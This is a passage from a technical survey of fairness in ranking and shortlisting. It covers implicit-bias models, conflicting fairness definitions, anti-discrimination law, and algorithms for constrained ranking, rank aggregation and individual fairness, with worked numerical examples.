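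If both groups draw their merit from the same continuous distribution, the expected number of B candidates in the first k places of the true ranking is k times group B's share of the pool. This suggests a usable rule, which is to require that share in every prefix. If merit is also uniform between 0 and 1, and each group has at least as many members as the list has places, this rule provably recovers nearly all of the utility lost to bias. The relative loss shrinks towards zero as the list grows, under mild conditions on the position weights that the usual logarithmic weights meet.

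For example, suppose a committee picks 100 people from two groups of 500 and values group B at half its true merit. About 250 members of group A have a merit above .5, so group A fills the whole list, whose average merit is about .90. Reserving half the places for group B brings in the best 50 from each group and raises the average to about .95, which is as good as an unbiased committee could expect. Unlike correcting the scores, this does not require knowing how strong the bias is. The result is less reassuring for a list of four, because the proof gives only the rate at which the loss shrinks.

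Celis and colleagues tested the idea on the scores of 384,977 people who took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009. They treated the scores as true merit, simulated a biased manager who ranks 100 of 1,000 candidates, and found that a wide range of minimum shares clearly improved the list. Even with an unbiased manager, only very high minimum shares noticeably lowered utility.

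In another simulation they assumed that the exam itself understated women's merit, and scaled up women's scores until the averages for men and women were equal. Setting a minimum share of women between 11% and 19.4% raised the average merit of the 10,000 admitted students, and 15% raised it most. Women were 25% of exam takers, so a proportional target would have been too high. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out than men's, even after the adjustment, which left fewer women at the very top. The case for a proportional target therefore depends on the groups having the same distribution of merit, not just the same average.

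These models cover one-off decisions about one or more disadvantaged groups. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) models a panel that learns from the people it selects. The panel's bias falls at a rate of roughly one over the shortlist size with the rule, compared with one over the number of candidates without it, which is far slower when the pool is large.

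Setting limits for each group separately can still leave out people who belong to two groups. Zehlike and colleagues warn that a list can be proportional by gender and by race but include too few Black women. For instance, four places could go to two white women and two Black men. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) applies the biased-score model to such cases and argues for constraints on combinations of groups.

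All of this assumes that the employer wants the best candidates. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi stress that a manager prejudiced against a group can interview its members and hire none of them.

### Requirements that cannot hold together

People who agree about the scores may still want requirements that are mathematically incompatible. For example, equal average exposure and exposure in proportion to average score can both hold only if the groups' average scores are equal. In the pool of ten, proportional exposure gives group B 45% of the attention, while equal exposure gives it 50%. If B's scores are 0.8 times its true merit, exposure in proportion to true merit would give it 51%, so believing that the scores understate B's merit by this much removes most of the conflict.

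Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, prove a less obvious conflict. They consider AI agents that contact people on behalf of a dating platform's users. Some people welcome such contact and others find it a nuisance, so attention can be a burden. Suppose the platform can contact a fraction q of all users and chooses the most willing people in each group. Exposure parity means contacting the same fraction of each group, and burden parity means that both groups receive the same number of unwanted contacts per member. The theorem states that both hold only if

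$$m_A(q) = m_B(q)$$

where $m_A(q)$ is the average willingness of the most willing fraction q of group A. It is not enough for the groups to have the same overall average.

One estimate of the size of the conflict comes from a survey of 2,499 users of a dating platform, in which women were less willing than men to deal with another person's agent. When the platform contacts 10% of users, contacting women and men at equal rates gives women 1.69 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men. Equalizing unwanted contacts means contacting women at only 70% of the rate for men. When the platform contacts half of all users, the first figure falls to 1.13 times and the second rises to 91%. Equal contact rates reduced the number of welcome contacts by at most 2.3%, so the choice between the two kinds of fairness mattered much more than any loss of efficiency.

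This theorem applies directly to choosing a top K, but not to the order within it. The same arithmetic works for a shortlist if selection burdens applicants, for example with a day of tests. In the pool of ten, A A B B selects two of the five applicants in each group. If each score is the probability that an applicant is qualified, this selection includes an expected 0.15 unqualified people from group A and 0.45 from group B.

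Leshchikova and colleagues also show that unreliable scores can make exposure look fairer than it is. When few people can be selected, random errors push more members of a group over the cutoff, but often the wrong ones. This increases both the group's exposure and its burden.

Other theorems are about classifiers and scores, where the best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims were correct, and researchers later proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can pass both tests.

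Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) generalize this in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They consider tests that compare the average of some quantity between two groups, such as the share of people a model approves. They prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, a model can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail another one. For instance, two groups can have the same average score while one has more very high scores. Comparing their average scores would show no difference, even though that group will take most of the places in a short list.

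The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each test measures the vector's component in one direction, so a difference perpendicular to every tested direction goes undetected. Under assumptions about how smoothly the data vary, adding well-chosen tests reduces the largest difference that can go undetected, but never to zero.

The paper concludes that no finite checklist can certify fairness, which is true if fairness means that no possible test finds a difference between the groups. Few people want that much. A model that passes the whole checklist may fail a further test because of a difference that nobody considers unfair, such as one in favorite sports. An employer with a specific aim, such as two places for each group, can still get a proof that the aim is met.

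The theorem assumes that a person's result depends only on their own data. It therefore applies directly to the scores behind a ranking, but only by analogy to the ranking itself, because whether someone reaches the top K also depends on who else applied. The analogy is close when the pool is very large, because the score needed to reach the top K then hardly changes from one pool to the next. It is weak for small pools, such as ten applicants for four places.

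*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) makes a broader claim. One of its theorems implies that if even the best decision rule has a high average loss for one group, requiring equal average loss across groups raises the overall loss to at least that group's level. Than lists ranking as an application, but the bound assumes that no rule can serve a group better than the best overall rule does. When candidates compete for the same places, a ranking can always help one group by harming another, so the theorem fits comparisons between separate searches better than those between candidates in one list.

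### Preferences by group and the law

Most of these requirements use a candidate's group to help decide their place in the ranking, which may be illegal in hiring. The main US statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2), forbids employers to reject someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and forbids employment agencies to refuse a referral on the same grounds. It also bans adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, by group. For example, if a test scores group B at 0.8 of true merit, the statute prohibits the obvious correction of dividing B's scores by 0.8 when B is defined by one of these characteristics.

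Title VII also restricts practices that disproportionately exclude a group, known as disparate impact, unless the employer shows that they are job related and necessary for the business. An employer can therefore be sued either for using a sorted list unchanged or for changing it. The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion test on which white candidates had done better. The Court held that to justify such a step, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that a statistical imbalance alone is not enough.

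The statute makes exceptions for businesses on or near a reservation, which may prefer Native Americans who live there, and for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin. The Supreme Court also upheld some voluntary affirmative action plans in 1979 and 1987. But in June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its guidance on such plans (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). That does not change the statute or the Court's decisions, but *Employers likely to face 'increased scrutiny' of affirmative action programs* (WisBusiness, 2026) quotes a law firm's warning that employers with such plans should expect closer examination.

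According to Proskauer's *EEOC and DOJ Release Guidance on DEI and Workplace Discrimination*, the EEOC says that placing people on a candidate "slate" (a shortlist), or excluding them from one, can be discriminatory. Reserving two shortlist places for each sex or race is therefore legally risky for a US employer, even at the interview stage.

EU law permits "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, within limits that vary between countries. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Citing this case, *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) concludes that methods that treat groups differently to equalize their results are unlikely to be lawful. Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, also argues that fairness methods in hiring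 software often conflict with equal treatment.

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) leaves open whether re-ranking is lawful only between equally qualified candidates. If so, an employer who replaces an applicant who scored .85 with one who scored .75 would have to show that the two are equally qualified despite their scores, so whether the re-ranking is lawful also depends on what the scores measure.

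The law can therefore conflict with the technical advice. Zehlike and colleagues note that re-ranking a finished list guarantees a protected group its share of visibility, but that intervening at the moment of decision may lead to a legal challenge. An employer can reduce this risk by improving the test or recruiting more widely, neither of which requires using group membership to decide anyone's position. Title VII does not apply to rankings outside employment, such as lists of apartments or research papers, though other laws may.

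### Is it a problem that there are so many definitions?

Singh and Joachims conjectured that fairness depends on the purpose of a ranking, which would mean that no single definition suits every ranking. On this view, someone responsible for the decision should choose the fairness requirement, and the algorithm should only carry it out. Much of the work on count constraints already works this way. Zehlike and colleagues support this view by arguing that fairness is never purely technical and always depends on values and the context of use.

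Having many fairness tests to choose from lets the operator of a ranking pick a flattering one. An employer who uses the sorted list A A A B could truthfully report that it passes the coin-toss test, meets a 40% minimum (rounded down) and, if the scores are accurate, contains no pairwise mistakes, without mentioning that group B makes up half of the applicants but gets a quarter of the interviews. This worry is realistic, since the developer in the COMPAS dispute could defend its tool with a test that it passed.

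Definitions of fairness serve different purposes, which explains why none has prevailed and justifies having several. It does not justify choosing one after seeing the results. An employer who assumes that scores are accurate when defending a sorted list, for example, should not assume that they are biased when defending a quota for the same job. An operator can make the choice easier to trust by recording the requirement, the target, the position weights and the assumed bias in the scores before producing a list, so that critics can dispute the assumptions directly.

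The table below suggests a requirement for common combinations of purpose and belief. Where the law restricts preferences based on group membership, some of these requirements may be usable to check a list but not to produce one.

| Purpose of the list | Belief about the scores | Suitable requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best people for one job | Accurate for everyone | Sort by score | Does nothing about earlier disadvantage |
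| Interview everyone on the list | Too low for one group, but right within each group | Minimum number in the top K, near the pool share if the groups are equally able | Lowers quality if the belief is wrong |
| Call people in order until one accepts | Too low for one group, but right within each group | Minimum number in every prefix | Stricter, so more costly if the belief is wrong |
| Meet a legal quota | Any | Minimum number in every list, rounded up | Ignores attention and order |
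| Find out whether a process may be biased | No firm belief | Statistical test against random draws | Weak evidence in short lists |
| Share attention over many lists | Accurate | Exposure in proportion to merit | Depends on the position weights |
| Share attention over many lists | Biased in unknown ways | Equal average exposure among qualified candidates | Someone must decide who is qualified |
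| Match candidates with many different employers | Accurate for each employer | No candidate would gain by trading places | Gives equal exposure if there is only one employer |
| Give each person a fair chance | Uncertain, with known error | Lottery based on the probability of being among the best | A single draw still leaves someone with nothing |
| Choose whose files experts read | Correct on average, but less informative about one group | Same fraction of each group's qualified candidates in every prefix | Needs calibrated probabilities and unbiased experts |
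| Assess every group accurately | Reliable evidence of merit exists apart from the scores | Minimum pairwise accuracy for each group, weighted towards the top K | Inherits any bias in the evidence |

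## Computing a list that meets limits on group numbers

An employer who has set limits on group numbers still has to find the best list that satisfies them. A computer can try every list if the pool is small, but not if a thousand people apply for ten places. Fast methods exist for some kinds of limits, but for others probably no method is fast in every case.

### One score and one group per candidate

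Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, study a general version of the problem. The employer can set a minimum $L_{g,k}$ and a maximum $U_{g,k}$ for every group g in every prefix of length k. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if candidate i takes position j and 0 otherwise. With scores $s_i$ and position weights $v_j$, the task is

$$\max_x \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_i\,v_j\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{g,k} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i \in g} x_{ij} \;\le\; U_{g,k} \quad \text{for all } g \text{ and } k$$

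Each position must also hold exactly one candidate, and no candidate can hold two.

If the limits are all maximums, a greedy method works. It fills the list from the top, giving each position to the best remaining candidate whom the limits allow. Suppose that at most half of every prefix, rounded up, may come from group A. In the pool of ten, the method first takes the A with .95. The first two places may include only one A, so it skips the As with .90 and .85 and takes the B with .80. The first three places may include two As, so it goes back to the A with .90, and then takes the B with .75. The result is A B A B. If the maximum of two As applies only to the whole shortlist, the same method returns A A B B.

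Celis and colleagues prove that this method finds a valid list whenever one exists, and that no valid list has a higher utility. The proof requires that each candidate belong to at most one group with limits. Suppose another valid list first differs from the greedy one at position k, and the greedy choice for that position appears further down. Swapping the two candidates cannot lower utility, because it moves the better one up. The swap also breaks no maximum, because the candidate who moves down only makes room in their own group, and the list has no other member of the greedy choice's group between the two positions.

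FA\*IR fills its list in the same way, so the theorem also shows that this list has the highest utility of any that meets its table of minimum numbers. With two groups, a minimum for one is the same as a maximum for the other. If group B must have at least two of the first four places, group A can have at most two.

If the n candidates are already sorted by score, the greedy method takes about n + Kp steps, where p is the number of groups. That is fast enough to run for every search on a large website.

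A result about linear programs in the same paper also applies to lotteries, which choose a ranking at random. When each candidate belongs to one group and all limits are whole-number maximums, a lottery that meets the maximums only on average has no higher expected utility than the best single list that meets them. An employer can therefore require every list to meet the maximums without losing expected utility. In contrast, sometimes only a lottery can satisfy exposure rules.

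With three or more groups, minimums can make the greedy method fail. Suppose the first two places must include one member of group B and one of group C. No limit applies to the first place alone, so the method may give it to someone from group A, leaving one place for both B and C. Rewriting the minimums as maximums doesn't help. A minimum for B becomes a maximum for everyone outside B, and likewise for C, so members of A count towards two limits.

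Celis and colleagues solve this case exactly by turning it into a network flow problem, in which units travel through links of limited capacity at the lowest total cost. Each unit represents one place on the list. It enters a chain of links that belongs to one group and leaves the chain at the position it will fill. A unit passes through link k only if its position is among the first k, so the link's capacity enforces the maximum number of group members in those positions. A large reward for using the link enforces the minimum.

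The calculation takes about K²n log n steps. For ten places and a thousand applicants, that is around a million steps, which a computer finishes almost at once. For a hundred places and a million items, it is about 200 billion steps, compared with roughly a million for the greedy method. Celis and colleagues leave open whether a much faster exact algorithm exists when the limits include both minimums and maximums.

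### Several attributes per candidate

Employers may want limits on gender and race at the same time, and these can clash. Suppose an employer has two places to fill and wants at least two women and at least one Black candidate. If the pool is two White women and one Black man, the employer can meet either limit alone but not both, because the two women would take both places and both are White.

The simple checks for separate groups don't show whether a valid list exists in such cases. The minimums here add up to three, which is more than the number of places, but a Black woman in the pool would count towards both minimums and make a valid list possible.

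For two attributes, such as gender and race, a flow network still works if the limits apply only to the whole shortlist and utility is the sum of the candidates' scores. Each candidate is a link from their gender to their race, and the capacities of the links into each gender and out of each race enforce the limits. Celis and colleagues leave open whether a fast exact method exists for two attributes in general, including limits on every prefix.

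A third attribute makes the problem much harder. Suppose an employer wants ten interviewees, no two of whom share a university, a home town or a previous employer. Celis and colleagues prove that merely deciding whether a valid list exists is NP-hard when candidates can have three or more attributes, even when the limits are all of this kind, with at most one person for each attribute value. A method that is fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

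The problem remains hard in general even if small violations are allowed. Celis and colleagues also prove that, for any constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish pools that have a valid list from pools in which every list exceeds some maximum by a factor of more than c.

These results matter less for typical hiring limits. The hard cases require many different universities or home towns, while limits on gender, race and age band produce only a few combinations, each shared by many candidates. Candidates with the same combination differ only in score, so an algorithm just has to decide how many to take from each combination and in which positions. Celis and colleagues do this with dynamic programming, which builds the best long list from the best shorter ones. With ten places and four combinations, the algorithm has to consider 1,001 sets of counts. With 40 combinations, it has to consider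 about ten billion, so the method suits a few broad categories but not detailed ones.

When there are many combinations, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation that handles only maximums. It goes through all pairs of a candidate and a position, from most to least valuable, and accepts each pair that breaks no limit. A second pass fills any positions left empty.

Let Δ be the largest number of attributes that any candidate has. The algorithm guarantees a list with at least 1/(Δ+2) of the best possible value. Each accepted pair can block at most Δ+2 pairs of the best list: one with the same candidate, one with the same position and one for each of the candidate's attributes. Each blocked pair is worth no more than the accepted one, because the algorithm takes the most valuable pairs first.

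This is a weak guarantee for an employer. With three attributes, it ensures only a fifth of the best value, and the list may contain up to twice the permitted number from a group, because the second pass ignores the places the first pass filled. A group limited to two of four places could therefore fill all four. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that doubling a limit of half the places leaves no limit. They expect better results in practice, because the bad cases require very valuable candidates with many attributes. They also prove that no fast algorithm can improve the factor much in general unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

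The guarantee also requires that, for every position, there be at least K candidates whose attributes all have maximums that rise at that position. Celis and colleagues say that this is almost never a problem in practice, but common limits can violate the requirement. If each of two groups may fill at most half of every prefix, rounded up, each group's maximum is one for the first position and still one for the first two. Neither maximum rises at the second position, so no candidate in the pool of ten qualifies there, even though A B A B is a valid list.

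For a short list with many attributes, an integer-programming solver is usually a better choice. It finds the best valid list or proves that none exists, but there is no guarantee of how long it will take.

### Changing the formula instead of the list

Celis and colleagues were thinking mainly of documents and web pages. They warn that when the method ranks people, two candidates of equal value can have different chances of a high place because of their attributes. An employer can avoid this by using one formula for everyone and adjusting its weights.

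*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) describes a college that weights school grades and SAT scores equally and admits the top 500 applicants. Those 500 include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but the college wants at least 200 and 50. An algorithm then searches for weights between .45 and .55 that would admit enough of both groups, such as .54 for grades and .46 for the SAT. If there are none, it reports failure, and the college can decide whether to accept a larger change, such as .6 and .4.

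With two components, each applicant's score changes along a straight line as weight shifts from one component to the other. The top K can change only where two of these lines cross, so the algorithm needs to check only a limited number of weights. Cai gives scores for five applicants who compete for two places:

| Applicant | Test 1 | Test 2 | Equal weights | 60% for test 1 | 70% for test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
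| P | .90 | .90 | .900 | .900 | .900 |
| Q | .40 | .70 | .550 | .520 | .490 |
| R | .50 | .60 | .550 | .540 | .530 |
| S | .70 | .35 | .525 | .560 | .595 |
| T | .80 | .20 | .500 | .560 | .620 |

Suppose T is the only member of group B, which must get one place. P always comes first. With equal weights, Q and R tie for second place. As the weight on test 1 rises, R takes second place, then S does from about 56%, and T does above 60%. At exactly 60%, S and T tie, and the formula meets the requirement only if T wins the tie.

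The smallest change of weights that works always lies on a border like this, so the slightest move back towards the old formula would drop T again. Cai therefore also offers the alternative goal of losing as little utility as possible under the original formula. P and T together score 1.40 with equal weights, compared with 1.45 for the original pair, a loss of 3.4%. This loss is the same for every weight on test 1 from 60% upwards, so the employer can choose a weight well away from the border, such as 80%, although the new formula then differs more from the original.

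A new formula cannot always do what re-ranking can. P did best on both tests, so every formula with positive weights ranks P first, and group B could never get a place if there were only one. In the pool of ten, each applicant has only one score, so there are no weights to change. A new formula, like bonus points, also does not guarantee how many places group B will get next year.

Asudeh and colleagues proposed algorithms for this approach in 2019. According to Cai, these algorithms become very slow as the number of components grows and don't handle ties properly. Cai's earlier paper, from 2025, handles ties and larger datasets but only one protected group.

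Ties are the main difficulty with several groups. Cai accepts a formula if at least one way of breaking its ties meets the limits. Suppose all applicants have the same score, and each of many overlapping groups needs a representative. Checking the formula then means finding K people who together cover all the groups, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Finding a fair formula is at least as hard as checking one, so it is also NP-hard, even when the formula has only two components.

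The problem is still hard when the list is short. Assuming a standard conjecture about computing time, Cai proves that no algorithm can be substantially faster than trying every set of K candidates if the number of groups grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four candidates from a thousand.

These proofs concern the worst case, in which every applicant is tied. So many ties are plausible if the scores are star ratings or pass marks, but not if they are averages of detailed grades. Cai's algorithm also avoids most of the computation when there are few groups, because tied applicants with the same group memberships are interchangeable. If ten places are tied, two overlapping protected groups give four kinds of applicant and at most 286 ways to fill the places, while five such groups can give 32 kinds and over a billion ways.

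If K is small and the number of groups is fixed, the search takes time nearly proportional to n for formulas with two or three components. For formulas with d ≥ 4 components, the time grows roughly as n^⌊d/2⌋, so a formula with six components and a thousand applicants could need about a billion steps, times a smaller factor. If the number of components is unlimited, the search is NP-hard even for a single protected group.

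Cai argues that using one formula for everyone also avoids the legal risk of applying different criteria to different groups, and cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The case fits this argument poorly, because New Haven gave everyone the same test and lost for discarding the results afterwards. A college that adjusts its weights after seeing who would get in is doing something similar. Setting the weights before anyone applies, using data from earlier years, is probably safer legally.

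### Merging several judges' rankings

Sometimes there is no common score. Three interviewers may each rank the same applicants, and the employer wants one ranking that is as close as possible to all three and meets the limits. Researchers call this problem fair rank aggregation.

They usually measure closeness in one of two ways. Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Spearman footrule distance is the total number of positions that the candidates move. In the pool of ten, giving two of the first four places to group B moves the A with .85 from third place to fifth, and two Bs each move up one place. The Kendall tau distance from the sorted order is 2, and the footrule distance is 4.

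The closest valid ranking under Kendall tau is easy to find when there is a single ranking and a limit on the top K. Ando and Yokoi show that the distance equals the sum of the chosen candidates' original positions minus K(K+1)/2. Here the distance is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 − 10 = 2. The algorithm therefore only has to choose the K candidates with the smallest sum of positions that the limits allow, and keep everyone else in their original order.

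*Fair Rank Aggregation* (2022) turns this into a method for several judges. For each judge, the method finds the valid ranking closest to the judge's own, and then it returns whichever of these has the smallest total distance to all the judges. Suppose three judges rank six candidates, and the first two places must include one from each group:

| Ranking | Order | Total Kendall tau distance to the judges |
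|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | B1 A1 A2 B2 A3 B3 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | A1 B1 B2 A2 A3 B3 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | A1 B1 A2 B2 B3 A3 | 4 |
| Best valid ranking | A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3 | 3 |

Each judge's ranking already meets the requirement, so the method returns one of them unchanged, with a total distance of 4. The best valid ranking disagrees with each judge about only one pair.

The paper proves that the total distance is at most three times the smallest possible. The proof uses the judge whose ranking is closest to the best valid ranking. The distance between those two rankings is at most the average over all judges. The valid ranking closest to this judge's ranking is no further from it than the best valid ranking is, so the two valid rankings are at most twice the average distance apart. Replacing the best valid ranking with the one closest to this judge's therefore adds at most twice the average to each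 judge's distance, and the total at most triples. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality and for any fairness rule, as long as an algorithm can find the closest valid ranking.

Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint*, object that the result depends too much on one judge. For limits on the top K, their method first selects the top K using each candidate's average position across the judges. It fills each group's minimum with the group's candidates who have the best averages, then gives the remaining places to the next best candidates the maximums allow. It then orders the top K and the rest separately, using an existing algorithm that can get as close to the best order as desired. In the example above, A1 and B1 have the best averages, and the method can return the best valid ranking.

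This lowers the guarantee under Kendall tau from three times the smallest total distance to just over twice that distance. The choice of the top K minimizes disagreements between the top K and the rest, so these add up to no more than the total distance of the best valid ranking. Disagreements within the two parts together add at most slightly more than that distance, which gives the factor of just over two.

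For other fairness rules, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a factor of 2.881, again if an algorithm can find the closest valid ranking. This result covers limits on several prefixes and can even apply when nobody knows who belongs to which group. The proven guarantees are still weaker with limits than without any fairness rule, where known algorithms come arbitrarily close to the smallest total distance.

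*Fairness in Aggregation*, from May 2026, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best shortlist under the footrule distance while meeting the group limits. The algorithm treats candidates left off the list as if they were in position K+1 and writes the problem as a linear program. Solutions to linear programs often contain fractions, such as half a place for each of two people, and rounding these can break the limits. The paper proves that this program always has a best solution in whole numbers, which a standard method can find, so the list meets the limits exactly.

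The proof depends on each candidate belonging to one group and on the limits applying to the whole list. If there are limits on a shorter prefix, the set of possible solutions can have fractional corners. Celis and colleagues show this with an example that has four candidates and a limit on the first two places.

For a full ranking of everyone under the footrule, *Fairness in Aggregation* lowers the proven factor from three to two. Between any two rankings, the total of all moves up equals the total of all moves down, so the algorithm can count only the moves up and double them. It first finds the valid top K with the smallest total of moves up, then arranges everyone else to add the least distance. Neither part can add more distance than the best valid ranking has in total.

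In experiments, the results were much better than the guarantee. On rankings of 268 movies by seven users, with limits for eight genres, a refined version of the algorithm came within 2% to 3% of the smallest total distance, as computed by an integer-programming solver. Its total was 13% to 15% lower than the 2022 method's. On experts' rankings of American football players, it was within 1% of the smallest total. Two datasets are limited evidence, but the factors of two and three describe rare worst cases more than typical ones.

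Judges often leave candidates tied, but most of these methods assume there are no ties. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (Nigam, Springael and Sörensen, 2026) shows that breaking ties arbitrarily can favor one group. Its method looks for the closest fair ranking, which may contain ties. The fairness requirement compares how often each group's candidates rank above the other's over the whole list, so it does not guarantee either group a minimum number of places in the top K.

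### A gap in a proof and more general limits

The factor of 2.881 for limits on several prefixes depends on finding the valid ranking closest to a single judge's ranking. A version of *Fair Rank Aggregation* posted online gives a greedy algorithm for limits on every b-th prefix, but in July 2026 Ando and Yokoi reported a gap in the algorithm's proof.

Their example has five candidates, A1, A2, B1, B2 and C, in that order. The limits allow at most one A in the first two places and two in the first four. The algorithm returns A1 B1 A2 B2 C, which reverses only one pair. The proof that no valid ranking is better relies on improving any other valid ranking, such as A1 C B1 B2 A2, by swapping two candidates. Swapping C and A2 gives A1 A2 B1 B2 C, which is closer to the original ranking but breaks the limit on the first two places. The proof accounts for the limit on the first four places but not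 for that one.

The algorithm is still correct, and Ando and Yokoi prove this differently. They use the Bruhat order, in which one ranking lies below another if a series of swaps, each adding exactly one reversed pair, turns the first into the second. The greedy ranking lies below every other valid ranking that keeps the original order between the checked positions. Breaking that order only adds reversed pairs, so the greedy ranking has the fewest reversed pairs of any valid ranking.

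The new proof covers limits set at every b-th prefix, provided the shares give whole numbers at those prefixes. It does not automatically cover the version in the 2022 conference paper, which rounds the limits at every position. For separate groups, Ando and Yokoi's condition is that the limits never fall and grow proportionally no faster than the length of the prefix. A minimum of one half, rounded down, grows too fast because it is zero for the first place and one for the first two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may still work with such limits.

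Their theorem also covers limits that earlier methods could not handle. It applies whenever the permitted sets form a matroid, a structure in which choosing the best available member at each step always gives the best set. Limits on separate or nested groups have this structure. An example of nested limits is requiring at least four Europeans in the top ten and at most two people from France. A rule that every person in the top ten must fit a department with a free place also qualifies. Limits on both gender and race generally don't, because these groups overlap without one containing the other.

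When several prefixes have limits, their matroids must also be compatible. Ando and Yokoi give an example with 12 candidates in which the limits on the first six and the first eight places use unrelated groupings. Two natural greedy methods each reverse 21 pairs, while another valid ranking reverses 20. If three or more prefixes have unrelated matroids, even finding a valid ranking is NP-hard.

The approximation guarantees for several judges carry over to the more general limits, with a factor of just over two for a limit on the top K and 2.881 for limits on several prefixes. Under Kendall tau, Ando and Yokoi prove that limiting the number from each group in the top K makes the problem NP-hard even with two judges, so an exact algorithm that is always fast is unlikely. Without limits, two judges are easy to reconcile, because either judge's ranking has the smallest possible total distance.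 An employer with several interviewers who wants a provably best shortlist is therefore better off measuring closeness with the footrule.

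## Protecting individuals while meeting group limits

A list can meet every group limit and still treat two similar people very differently. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of a search for "Brand Strategist" on the job portal XING, where the top ten results pass FA\*IR's test for gender. The man in fifth place scored 139 for work experience and 25 for education. A woman who scored 123 and 56 was 30th, where far fewer employers would see her.

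No group rule caused this gap, since XING produced the order by itself. XING may have considered more than these two numbers, because it ranked a man with 146 and 57 first and a woman with 220 and 102 tenth. FA\*IR's test only counts how many places each group holds, so it cannot detect such gaps, whatever their cause.

Group limits can also create new gaps between applicants. In the pool of ten, if two must come from each group, the A applicant with .85 loses an interview while the A applicant with .90 is unaffected.

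### Giving similar people similar scores

The method of Lahoti and colleagues, iFair, changes the data before the ranking starts. It replaces each person's record with a mixture of a few typical profiles, giving most weight to the profiles closest to that person. The program chooses the profiles to minimize

$$\lambda \sum_{i} \lVert x_i-\tilde x_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \mu \sum_{i,j}\bigl(d(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)-d(x_i^*,x_j^*)\bigr)^2$$

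Here $x_i$ is person i's original record, $\tilde x_i$ is its replacement, $x_i^*$ is the original without protected attributes such as gender, and d measures the distance between two records. The left-hand sum penalizes lost information. The right-hand sum penalizes changes in the distances between people, compared with their original records without protected attributes. The weights λ and μ set the balance between the two sums. An ordinary regression model then scores people from the new records.

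Lahoti and colleagues compared iFair with FA\*IR on 57 XING searches and 43 Airbnb searches. They measured ranking quality by how well the top ten matched a ranking by deserved score. They measured individual fairness by consistency, which is 1 minus the average difference between a candidate's score and the scores of the ten most similar candidates.

| Data | Method | Ranking quality | Consistency | Protected group's share of top ten |
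|---|---|---|---|---|
| XING | Original data | 1.00 | .93 | 32.5% |
| XING | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | .93 | .92 | 38.2% |
| XING | FA\*IR, p = 0.9 | .78 | .85 | 48.6% |
| XING | iFair | .76 | 1.00 | 31.1% |
| Airbnb | Original data | .68 | .72 | 47.4% |
| Airbnb | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | .67 | .72 | 48.6% |
| Airbnb | FA\*IR, p = 0.6 | .65 | .73 | 51.2% |
| Airbnb | iFair | .60 | .80 | 49.1% |

A moderate target in FA\*IR hardly changed consistency, so by this measure the group rule did little harm to individuals. iFair raised consistency on both datasets but lowered ranking quality, by about a quarter on XING.

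The perfect consistency on XING is not a strong result, because a model that gave everyone the same score would also achieve it. Consistency also compares scores, not positions, so if a model squeezes all scores close together, two similar people can have almost equal scores and still be 25 places apart. Lahoti and colleagues do not prove any limit on that distance. When they add FA\*IR after iFair to reach a required group share, it changes people's positions again.

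### Limiting how far anyone falls

*On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* measures how far a new ranking moves people down from their positions in a ranking it treats as the true order of merit. A new ranking has underranking γ if nobody's position is more than γ times their true one. In the pool of ten, A A B B moves the applicant with .85 from third place to fifth, so γ is 5/3, or about 1.67. B A B A also moves the best applicant from first place to second, which raises γ to 2. Because γ is a ratio, a fall from first to second counts as much as a fall from 100th to 200th.

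A limit on γ also keeps the best candidates from dropping out of the top K. If γ is 2, the five best candidates stay in the top ten, since the fifth can fall no lower than tenth.

Group limits inevitably push some candidates below their true positions. Suppose the limits apply to blocks of consecutive positions, such as pages of search results, and allow some group at most a share s of each block. This cap can come from the group's own maximum or from the other groups' minimums. If the n best candidates all belong to this group, they need at least n/s places, so the last of them falls from position n to position n/s or lower. No method can therefore guarantee a γ below 1/s. With a cap of one quarter, for example, someone may fall to four times their true position.

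The paper's algorithm achieves this bound for blocks. Suppose each block of four must contain one or two As and two or three Bs, so that s is one half. The algorithm first spreads out the true ranking, putting two people at the top of each block and leaving two places empty. No block can then have more than two people from the same group, and nobody's position is more than twice their original one. The algorithm then fills the empty places from the top, each time moving up the best candidate from further down whom the limits allow. These moves push nobody further down.

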